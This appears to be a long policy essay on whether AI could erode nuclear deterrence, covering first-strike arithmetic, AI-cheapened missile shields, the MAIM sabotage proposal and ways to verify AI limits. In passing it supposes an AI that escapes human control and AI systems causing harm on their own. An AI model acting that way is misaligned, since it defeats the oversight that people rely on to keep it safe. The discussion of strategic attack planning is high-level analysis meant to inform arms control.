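Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because nobody knows exactly where they are. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is well suited to finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. Even an imperfect system could narrow the area where a truck might be hiding, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to be sure of hitting it. Submarines are harder to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean distorts sound.

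Command networks pass warnings to a country's leaders and orders to its missile crews. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI could strengthen cyber defenses but is also a powerful tool for undermining them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the hardest part of the problem to judge, but suggests that a successful one might at least delay retaliation, giving the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining forces.

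In missile defense, AI could speed up the decision to fire, help tell warheads from decoys, and design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

No single route has to work perfectly if the others work fairly well. Suppose a country has 300 missiles with one warhead each. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 30. If cyberattacks keep half of the surviving crews from receiving their orders in time, the country launches 15 missiles, and a shield that stops 80 percent lets 3 through. Alone, the first strike would leave 30 missiles to retaliate, the shield would let 60 through, and the cyberattacks would leave 150 able to launch. The shield can also be much smaller in the combined attack, because it has to deal with 15 missiles instead of 300.

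The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a country probably could not be certain of destroying every weapon, or afford to stop a full attack, but that defenses could plausibly "mop up" what a first strike missed.

An attacker can be less confident of success when the weapons are on submarines. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a plan that misses a single boat could fail completely.

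### The argument that AI could make it affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that nuclear deterrence has survived because breaking it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. He thinks AI-led research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford several enormous projects at once. It could track submarines and mobile launchers with fleets of satellites and underwater drones, put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and build missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with very small warheads. He estimates that a strike with such missiles might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it.

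The tenfold figure rests on the idea that aerospace is mostly office work. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and found that research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration took 21 to 22 percent. AI could do much of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to production, including materials, technicians and parts.

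On those numbers, even if research and administration were free, costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because it involves engineers too and because design and testing account for most of the price of many parts. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

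But star trackers are expensive partly because their makers sell so few. A country that ordered tens of thousands would pay much less for each one, with or without AI, and would spread its own research costs over the whole constellation. AI would therefore cut the cost of that constellation by a smaller percentage than it would cut the cost of a small company's rockets.

In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes missile defense as "what makes the whole scheme viable", because even a well-executed first strike would probably miss some weapons. He proposes about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground, and believes a superpower could fit them into a normal defense budget.

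A constellation of 100,000 missile-defense satellites could be plausible if AI made them much cheaper. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million per satellite, they would cost $2.2 trillion. If AI cut this tenfold, the cost would be $220 billion, or $44 billion a year if each satellite lasted five years. At the office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, the constellation could engage about 128 missiles launched together. It could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles Russia had left after a successful first strike against it.

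### What AI can and cannot make easier

Cheaper engineering would not remove every obstacle to a shield:

| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | Develop and simulate many designs at once | Flight tests and other experiments |
| Manufacturing cost | Automate engineering, paperwork and some production | Materials, fuel and factories |
| Tracking | Combine data from many sensors | Decoys, jamming and missing data |
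| Time to decide | Fire as soon as the tracking is good enough | The wait for satellites to detect and track the missile |
| Burn time | Nothing, because the rival chooses it | Very little time to reach fast-burning missiles |
| Orbital motion | Arrange the satellites more efficiently | Most satellites out of range at any moment |

Faster decisions would help considerably, since removing a 30-second pause before firing cut the weight of Wright's evenly spaced satellites by almost two-thirds. But AI could also help the rival design missiles that burn out sooner, which would take away the time gained.

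The budget office's figures show how large the savings would have to be. Its space layer would cost about $743 billion over twenty years, as TWZ reported, and could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. If the cost rises in proportion, a layer able to engage 300 missiles would cost

$743 billion × (300 ÷ 10) = about $22 trillion

The United States would have to cut costs by a factor of roughly 110 to build it for $200 billion, a little more than the Pentagon's estimate for all of Golden Dome.

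Proportional scaling is a reasonable guess for missiles in one region, such as the silo fields of northern China. It overstates the cost for missiles spread around the world, and it understates the cost if the rival's missiles burn faster than the office assumes.

A tenfold saving would cut the price to $2.2 trillion, or about $110 billion a year. That annual cost is a tenth of the $1.1 trillion defense bill that Senate appropriators released in November 2026, so a determined government could pay it. If a first strike also destroyed nine-tenths of the 300 missiles, the shield would have to engage only 30, and the price would fall to about $220 billion. Better tracking and cheaper hardware could together achieve nearly all of the 110-fold reduction, although neither comes close alone.

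AI would take longer to reduce some costs, such as launch. If launch makes up 4 percent of the cost of the budget office's space layer, even free satellites would cut the layer's cost by a factor of only 25.

A first strike also changes the cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale illustrates his argument with a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, but that hundredfold fall is ten times as large as the one he forecasts. The starting ratio is also worse in published estimates. Lair and colleagues' constellation for one Chinese silo field costs a little over $1 billion per missile, while an additional missile might cost China $20 million. The defender would then spend about 50 times as much per missile as China, and about 5 times as much after a tenfold saving.

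However, if an American first strike could destroy nine of every ten new missiles, China would have to build ten for one to survive. Each surviving missile would cost China $200 million, and the United States could offset it for about $107 million. This calculation leaves out the price of the first-strike weapons and relies on Lair and colleagues' prices, which were already optimistic. It also doesn't apply to submarines that the United States cannot find. Still, it shows why a country might not be able to save its deterrent by adding silos if a rival could destroy most of them cheaply.

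### Why deterrence would probably survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the threatened country to respond at every step, often with simple tools. It could hang netting over roads, build trucks that look like missile launchers, or play recordings of submarines underwater. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. They cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

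AI could also help a country hide its launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection. A system that learns to recognize launchers depends on the quality of its data, and a rival can corrupt that data by changing how its missiles look in tests.

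Destroying a command network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", designed to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders were dead.

The attacker could not rehearse any of this. A trial attack on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war, and nobody can practice sinking every enemy submarine at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and then stake American cities on it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, even though the risk was far smaller.

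The Cold War offers a closer test. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s the Navy could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy thinks it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Either way, American leaders had an unusual advantage and did not use it, even though Soviet leaders feared they would.

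These are strong reasons to doubt that a government would launch a surprise attack based on an AI assessment that it could win. They are weaker in the kind of crisis that worried Kent, where leaders already expect a nuclear war. Winter-Levy acknowledges that American policy has long aimed at damage limitation and that its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In such a crisis, AI could make a first strike more tempting even if retaliation remained possible.

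### How threatened countries might adapt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of valuable work better than people. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that nuclear arsenals might resist even AGI. The weapons rely on old technology and are not connected to networks outsiders could hack, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

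They worry more about what governments would do to protect their arsenals. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. If the United States feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, it might give more people that authority. Other countries might build automatic systems like Perimeter, perhaps set to launch unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals. A desperate government could even threaten to damage the world's climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could prevent.

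Automatic retaliation could launch all the surviving missiles together, which would be more effective against a shield than leaving scattered crews to fire one at a time. But it could also start a war because of a faulty sensor, a missed message or a hacker, with no one able to stop it.

Governments may have another reason to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. They found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz discuss how AI could make such threats more effective. A leader who threatens to destroy the world over one lost province may be bluffing, but an automated system would carry out the threat.

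Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, doubt that modifications could fix every weakness AI might find in existing weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they favor preparing many different ways of delivering a retaliatory attack, including some that the United States developed but never deployed. This seems safer than an automatic launch system, though they admit it could provoke a destabilizing arms race.

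### Which side would be faster?

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly other countries adapt. If they adapt more slowly, the result is a "window of vulnerability".

AI research is accelerating. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). In his longer study, Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of his forecast looks too cautious.

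Other fields have also seen sudden advances. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict the shapes of complex proteins as accurately as the AI program AlphaFold soon did. They expect AI to save especially large amounts of time on problems whose answers are easy to check, because it can make thousands of attempts and only one has to succeed.

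Much of a missile shield's software and many of its components are easy to test, but nobody can easily check whether the whole shield would stop a rival's missiles and decoys. Although Pimpale concedes that even infinitely capable AI would at some point have to wait for people to run experiments, he estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build what it needed in two to five years.

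To put 100,000 interceptors in orbit in five years, a country would have to launch 20,000 a year. SpaceX launched its first 8,000 or so Starlink satellites at an average of roughly 1,300 a year. AI may help people build rockets, factories and launch sites faster, but they would still have to build many of them, in full view of a rival's satellites.

The rival has some quick responses and some very slow ones:

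| Response | Time needed | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Send submarines to sea and trucks out of their bases | Hours to days | A surprise attack |
| Make decoys and hide launchers | Relatively little, since the technology is simple | Tracking |
| Load more warheads onto existing missiles | For Russia, months on submarines and up to several years on ICBMs | Later layers of a shield, but not boost-phase interceptors |
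| Build silos | China began three fields in 2020 and had probably filled about a third of the silos five years later | A first strike and boost-phase interceptors |
| Modify a warhead | About a decade in the United States | Weaknesses in existing weapons |
| Build a new type of submarine | Eleven years for the first American Columbia-class boat, due in 2031 | A first strike |

A rival with its own advanced AI could speed up the slow responses. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good design tools long before the United States finished a project lasting two to five years. He thinks the lead could grow once AI contributes more to its own development and governments guard AI secrets more closely.

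*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore expects China to keep its deterrent. It is less confident about Russia, which has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and least confident about the smaller nuclear powers. The essay argues that deterrence gives these countries time, but that this only helps if they can use it to catch up.

Satellites and interceptors would give a rival some warning, but improvements in tracking might not. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States used better AI to analyze pictures and signals it already collects, other countries might not know that anything had changed. A Chinese planner could count the interceptors in orbit but would not know how many Chinese missiles would survive a US first strike. A shield too small to worry about in 2026 might be large enough to stop the survivors a few years later because of software that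 China had never seen.

If AI quickly gives one country an advantage, its rivals will have to rely first on the fastest responses, such as sending out mobile missiles or preparing to launch on warning. These are also among the most dangerous responses in a crisis. New submarines and better-protected missiles would be safer, but they take years to build.

### The effect of expecting it

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in which military researchers warned that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". That figure is a guess about secret American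 procedures, so it is better evidence of Chinese fears than of American abilities.

It is harder to show that these fears have changed China's forces. Stanciuc cites desert silos and a submarine missile test in July 2026 as examples of how China protects its arsenal. But China began building the silos well before today's AI existed, so concern about AI can at most be a reason to keep expanding its forces.

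Pimpale expects trouble long before anyone completes a shield, because countries that believe AI might defeat nuclear deterrence would have reason to build more weapons, prepare to launch sooner and threaten each other's satellites. They would also have reason to attack the chips and data centers behind a rival's AI.

Earlier missile defenses gave rivals no comparable target. A country that feared Golden Dome could watch the first satellites go up and see how well they worked before deciding what to do. Pimpale argues that sabotaging a rival's AI works only if it happens early, because a rival with a large enough lead will already have trained the systems it needs. A frightened government would therefore have to act on a forecast, when the leading country might have no plan to build a shield. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent.

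In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that a country might start a preventive war if it believed AGI would let its rival dominate completely. They argue that the danger is greatest when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI that way.

Winter-Levy argues that most leaders would presumably hesitate to risk a nuclear war to avoid losing an AI race, because they know what a nuclear war would be like but can only guess how bad losing the race would be. Sabotage that stops short of war is more likely, though it could easily go wrong. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

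The expectation of an AI-built shield could thus be destabilizing even if the shield is never built. It is likely to make rivals add weapons and could lead them to adopt riskier launch procedures. A deliberate war over a shield that is only forecast still seems unlikely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and to be careful about describing AI as a race for a "wonder weapon". A rival that hears such talk may spend the next ten years preparing for that weapon.

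## Which AI defenses would threaten a rival's deterrent, and could they be limited?

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most direct use of missile defense as a precedent for AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Citing the ABM Treaty, it urges governments to reach understandings against fortifying data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI.

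### Why leave a data center exposed?

MAIM is a response to the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone had it might develop weapons much faster than its rivals could counter them, perhaps including a missile shield good enough to end nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Even allies would worry that the country building it might lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect capable states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to building it.

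The United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from attacking because the other could destroy it in response. A nationwide missile shield would have removed that restraint on the country that built it, so the two governments agreed in the ABM Treaty to remain vulnerable, and each used satellites to check the other's compliance.

Under MAIM, states hold back because each can disable the other's AI projects. A country that heavily fortified its projects would no longer have to hold back, so its rival might disable them while it still could. Governments should therefore agree to leave their data centers vulnerable. They would check on each other by spying at first and through agreed inspections later.

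The ABM Treaty, however, preserved each side's ability to answer an attack, while an understanding against fortification would preserve each side's ability to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Nuclear deterrence works if both governments do nothing, but if a government ignored the threat of sabotage, MAIM would require its rival to notice in time and act.

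### Thresholds, spies and preventive war

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier criticized MAIM. They saw no obvious point at which a government should act, and doubted that it would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. They also found the threat hard to believe, since neither the United States nor China could disable hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. They argued that the threat would not necessarily deter anyone, because a country that gave up its program to avoid losing it would lose it anyway. They feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

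Others share these doubts. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that states will not sit by while a rival builds superintelligence, but finds the proposed limits unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Nuclear weapons were easier to detect because testing them released radioactive particles, and a data center would emit nothing similar. American and British aircraft caught such particles from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, though some American officials still did not believe the evidence, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts.

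Hendrycks and Khoja reply that what they call an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold. It begins when AI systems develop the next generation of AI entirely on their own. They say most forecasts put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, though one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could be days or weeks. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the line is.

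The cyberattack example is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, while a recursion might have no clear beginning. AI already helps to develop AI, and the human share of the work could shrink gradually until someone judges it negligible.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the race for superintelligence creates most of these dangers, with or without MAIM. A frightened government might attack on poor information even if MAIM had never been proposed. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* lends this some support. In its simplest model, a single-round game, sabotage is the best choice for both the United States and China, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. MAIM is meant to make such behavior more predictable through agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and eventually inspections.

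These measures would help, and most of them don't depend on threats of sabotage. The exception is the understanding against fortification, under which a government would leave its most valuable industry open to attack by a rival that might misjudge what was happening inside it.

### Four tests

The missile defense record suggests four ways to tell how much a defense should worry a rival.

A defense threatens a rival's deterrent mainly if it blocks retaliation, as a shield over cities does but one over missile silos does not. The threat is greater if the defense works better after its owner has struck first, as a leaky missile shield does.

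A rival will worry less if it can observe the defense's limits, as the superpowers did by counting launchers and photographing radars. It will also worry less if it can have the same defense, though Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share American defenses.

| | Blocks retaliation? | Works better after its owner attacks? | Can rivals observe its limits? | Can it be shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
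| AI-designed missile defense | Yes, if it works | Yes | Interceptors, but not software | With great difficulty |
| Fortified data centers | Not nuclear retaliation | Somewhat | Buildings, but not the work inside | The methods can |
| Software patching | Only retaliation by cyberattack | Slightly | Yes, if the fixes are public | Easily |
| Automated cyber defense | Only retaliation by cyberattack | Yes | Hardly at all | In part |
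| Protection against pandemics | No | Only if its owner releases a disease | Mostly | Easily |

AI-designed missile defense is the most problematic of these defenses. Like any other nationwide shield, it threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, and AI makes the shield's capability harder to judge. A rival could still count interceptors, but new software might double the number of warheads those interceptors could stop without changing anything visible from space.

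In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals would find ways around even a near-perfect shield, including ways that did not use missiles. If he is right, deterrence would survive but might become less stable. Missiles in silos are easy to count, and their owner can be fairly sure of controlling them. If a shield drove a rival to hidden or unusual means of delivery, everyone would be less certain about what weapons it had and who could use them.

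### Shield or silo?

Data centers are the hardest case because a fortified one resembles both a shielded city and a protected missile silo.

Mazarr wants countries to disperse, conceal and defend their AI facilities so that nobody can expect to gain from attacking them. He sees this protection as something like a missile silo, and calls it a counterpart to the secure forces that kept the nuclear peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its rivals develop, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and his colleagues see heavy fortification as more like a missile shield over cities, because it lets its owner safely seek dominance.

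Both arguments are right, but about governments with different fears. If a government mainly fears an attack on its own AI industry, fortification on both sides should calm it. If it fears that its rival is about to become unbeatable, the rival's fortification takes away its last chance to prevent that. Fortification is therefore probably least dangerous when the race is close and superintelligence still seems far off. It is most dangerous when the leader starts late and hurries, because the country behind can see that its chance to act is ending, as it can when a rival's missile shield is half-built.

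There is also a case for a limited defense of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and nobody wants criminals or terrorists to steal a dangerous model. They object only to fortification that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a limited defense would have the same problem as the interceptors in Alaska. Security good enough to stop a skilled criminal gang might also stop a weaker state, and Russia has more reason than China to fear being left behind. Better security would also keep out the foreign spies MAIM initially depends on.

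Mueller, who also has a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes the dilemma: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He adds that the United States would struggle to make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI industry is large, has many spare parts and is mostly privately owned.

### Patches and automated defenders

Software patching means finding flaws in programs and fixing them before attackers can use them. AI has made the finding much faster.

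Fixing software flaws is slower than finding them, because people have to write each repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Unfixed flaws can therefore accumulate. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, but defenders can't be sure which ones attackers will choose.

This delay matters to a rival because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A government with the best AI for finding flaws could report them all, or it could quietly repair its own systems and keep the flaws secret for use against others. The two policies look much the same from outside at first. The second policy would give the country some protection from retaliatory cyberattacks and more reason to launch its own.

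Publishing software patches removes most of the threat they could pose to a rival's deterrent. Rivals run much of the same software, so a public patch protects them too, and anyone can inspect it. Even secret patches do not stop a nuclear missile. A country that patches its own nuclear command network becomes more certain that it can retaliate, which makes it less likely to launch on a false alarm.

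Automated cyber defense uses AI to watch a network, find intruders and act against them without waiting for a person. Fearon thinks peace might be more likely if each side could break into the other's military networks about equally well, because neither could be sure its own systems would work in an attack. But if only one side could clear every intruder out of its own networks and also disable the other's, it might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a time.

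A rival would struggle to tell whether an automated system was purely defensive. In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI tools for defending and attacking networks have the same basic design. An automated defender that stays inside its owner's networks is much less threatening than one that pursues intruders into their own networks, but the two may differ by only a few lines of instructions. Sharing the whole system would let a rival practice attacking it, so it would be safer for governments to share only warnings about new attacks. They could also agree that no automated system may enter a network connected to nuclear weapons.

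### Protection against pandemics

Vaccines, air filters and early detection of new diseases do not threaten a rival's deterrent, because nuclear-armed states do not rely on biological weapons to deter attack. Most countries have renounced such weapons by treaty. These defenses are also easy to share, and every country gains when an outbreak elsewhere ends sooner.

The one exception is a secret vaccination program against a disease the government itself designed. Fearon notes that states have held back from using biological weapons partly because the weapons might infect their own people. Vaccinating the population would remove that worry. The vaccine would be useful mainly after the government's own attack, so a rival that discovered the program would be right to see it as preparation for one.

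Secrecy makes such a vaccine dangerous, since the vaccine gives its inventor no advantage once other countries can make it too. Filters and disease monitoring raise even less suspicion, because they work without anyone choosing a disease in advance.

### What could a rival count?

The ABM Treaty put limits on objects that satellites could see. The closest equivalents for AI are the factories that make advanced chips, the chips themselves and the data centers that hold them. *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of all three.

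A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a security processor sealed in with an AI chip. It can prove a claim about what the chip has done, or prevent the chip from breaking an agreed rule. For example, a laboratory could show that it was not training a powerful AI model on dangerous biological data, without revealing what it was doing instead. If someone tried to tamper with the device, it would disable itself.

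Two rivals would each suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own security processor, with every output passing through both. If the outputs did not match, the device would lock. Inspectors from both sides would watch the factories and take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a government slipped n tampered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

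chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of detection is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and less than 10 percent for 100. Sampling would therefore probably expose an attempt to equip a large secret data center, which needs many chips. It would be of little use against someone trying to steal a finished model, who might need only one tampered device.

A government could also avoid the devices by making chips without them, stockpiling older chips, or hiding some chips and claiming they were lost. The seal is a weak point because engineers can check a chip's logic mathematically but have no equally good way to prove that nobody can open its case undetected.

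Even an honest count would miss some things:

| What to limit | How a rival could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors and their launchers | Satellites and inspections | Better software for tracking and aiming |
| Chips and computing power | Registers, factory inspections and devices on chips | Hidden chips and more efficient programs |
| The work inside a data center | Devices on chips | Tampered chips |
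| Research on new defenses | Monitoring a country's whole research system | Technologies nobody thought to ban |

Countries could get around a cap on computing power much as they got around the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. They used MIRVs to put several warheads on each missile, and better programs would let them get more from the same number of chips. If AI speeds up the search for better programs, as it already seems to, the cap would constrain countries less every year.

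Inspectors would struggle to verify limits on AI defenses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes inspections under the treaty that banned medium-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet show conclusively what a model will do.

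Closer inspection would also reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept inspectors in nuclear power plants because a reactor reveals little about the rest of their armed forces, but inspecting the code and data of a leading AI model could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They call this an arms control "dead zone", where an inspection thorough enough to work is too intrusive to accept. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware. That could help with systems a government is willing to declare, but a government hiding a missile defense project would be unlikely to label it.

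Governments could also declare limits without fully proving that they comply. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI industries, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious "sovereignty guarantee", a promise not to develop technology that would undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. They cite the old limits on missile defense as evidence that such a promise can work for known technologies, even without special chips. To cover unforeseen technologies, outsiders would have to monitor a country's entire research system. This might become possible if AI running on registered chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

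The most practical way to limit an AI-designed missile shield is therefore to limit the number of interceptors rather than the AI. AI-designed interceptors still have to be put in silos or in orbit, where other countries can see them. This would not limit software that finds a rival's mobile missiles, so the number of interceptors allowed would have to be low enough that the rival could still retaliate even if the software found more of its missiles than expected.

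### Where the comparison fails

The 1972 ABM Treaty mainly limited hardware. After leaving the treaty, the United States took about fifteen years to install 44 interceptors. But a data center can copy an AI program in seconds, and an outside observer couldn't tell an improved version from the one it replaced.

The treaty also cost the civilian economy almost nothing, because giant radars and Sprint missiles had no other use. But the computers that could design an interceptor could also design medicines, so a limit strict enough to constrain military work much would be expensive.

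Governments also owned the weapons they were negotiating over, but private companies build most advanced AI. Some publish models for anyone to download, and governments can't use a treaty to recall a model once copies have spread. However, companies like to announce their achievements, so Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to stay fairly public. That would give rivals more warning than the Soviet Union gave about its missiles.

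Speed may be the most serious difference. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty took two and a half years, and they began almost three years after Johnson first asked for them. If the move from automated research to superintelligence took only months, a lead could become decisive before diplomats had agreed on definitions. Mazarr expects a slower and more uneven transition. He thinks AI will become superhuman in some fields long before others, and that factories will need years to turn its designs into weapons. If he is right, governments would have time to negotiate, but they would have to start before the danger was obvious. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that waits until it is far behind will have little to bargain with.

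Finally, the fear of a shared disaster may restrain governments less than it did in the Cold War. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and an AI that escapes control ruins everyone. In a simplified version, V is the value of winning, D is the damage from a catastrophe and p is its probability, whoever goes first:

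going first = (1 − p)V − pD

letting the rival go first = −pD

The advantage of going first is (1 − p)V. This doesn't depend on D, the harm from a catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe does not make anyone more cautious. With nuclear weapons, a country that held back could expect to avoid the catastrophe, but in Tan's race the rival will take the same risk anyway.

The conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption. If one country's restraint made its rival hold back too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites another study, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that before a race begins, cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the prize for coming first. In Tan's own model, verification would slow the race during development but make its last stage less stable. Sharing the winner's gains would reduce that danger, because the loser would no longer lose everything.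 Reagan's offer failed partly because it depended on a future president's goodwill. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of sharing that would be harder to take back, in which a rival could run the leading model privately on its own chips without being able to copy it.

### Defenses worth building anyway

A rival's objection to a defense is a reason to look closely at the defense, but not always a reason to give it up. Foreign intelligence services would not welcome better security at American hospitals and power companies, and American services would not welcome it at Chinese ones. But neither country needs the other's hospitals and power companies to be vulnerable in order to deter a nuclear attack.

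Deterrence also works poorly against many of the dangers that AI may create. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups making biological or chemical weapons. Such attackers may have no territory to threaten, and some would not care about retaliation. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own, more than a sudden bid for world domination. A state that gave up its protection against these dangers to reassure a rival would take a large risk and gain little trust.

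Such defenses may also give a country a competitive advantage. A 2026 RAND study argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding and recovering from AI-caused disruption. This gives governments a selfish reason to invest in recovery, which they can do without making anyone else less safe. Cost is the more likely obstacle. Mueller notes that backup systems and tighter security make companies less efficient, and that private firms may resist paying for protection they don't think they need.

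A few defenses are worth building even though they look military. The ability to trace an attack to its source helps prevent a government from retaliating against the wrong country, and Mueller finds no drawback to it. Each side also benefits when the other protects its nuclear command network from AI-enabled intrusion. If American researchers used AI to find a flaw in software that Chinese nuclear forces also relied on, telling China might make the United States safer.
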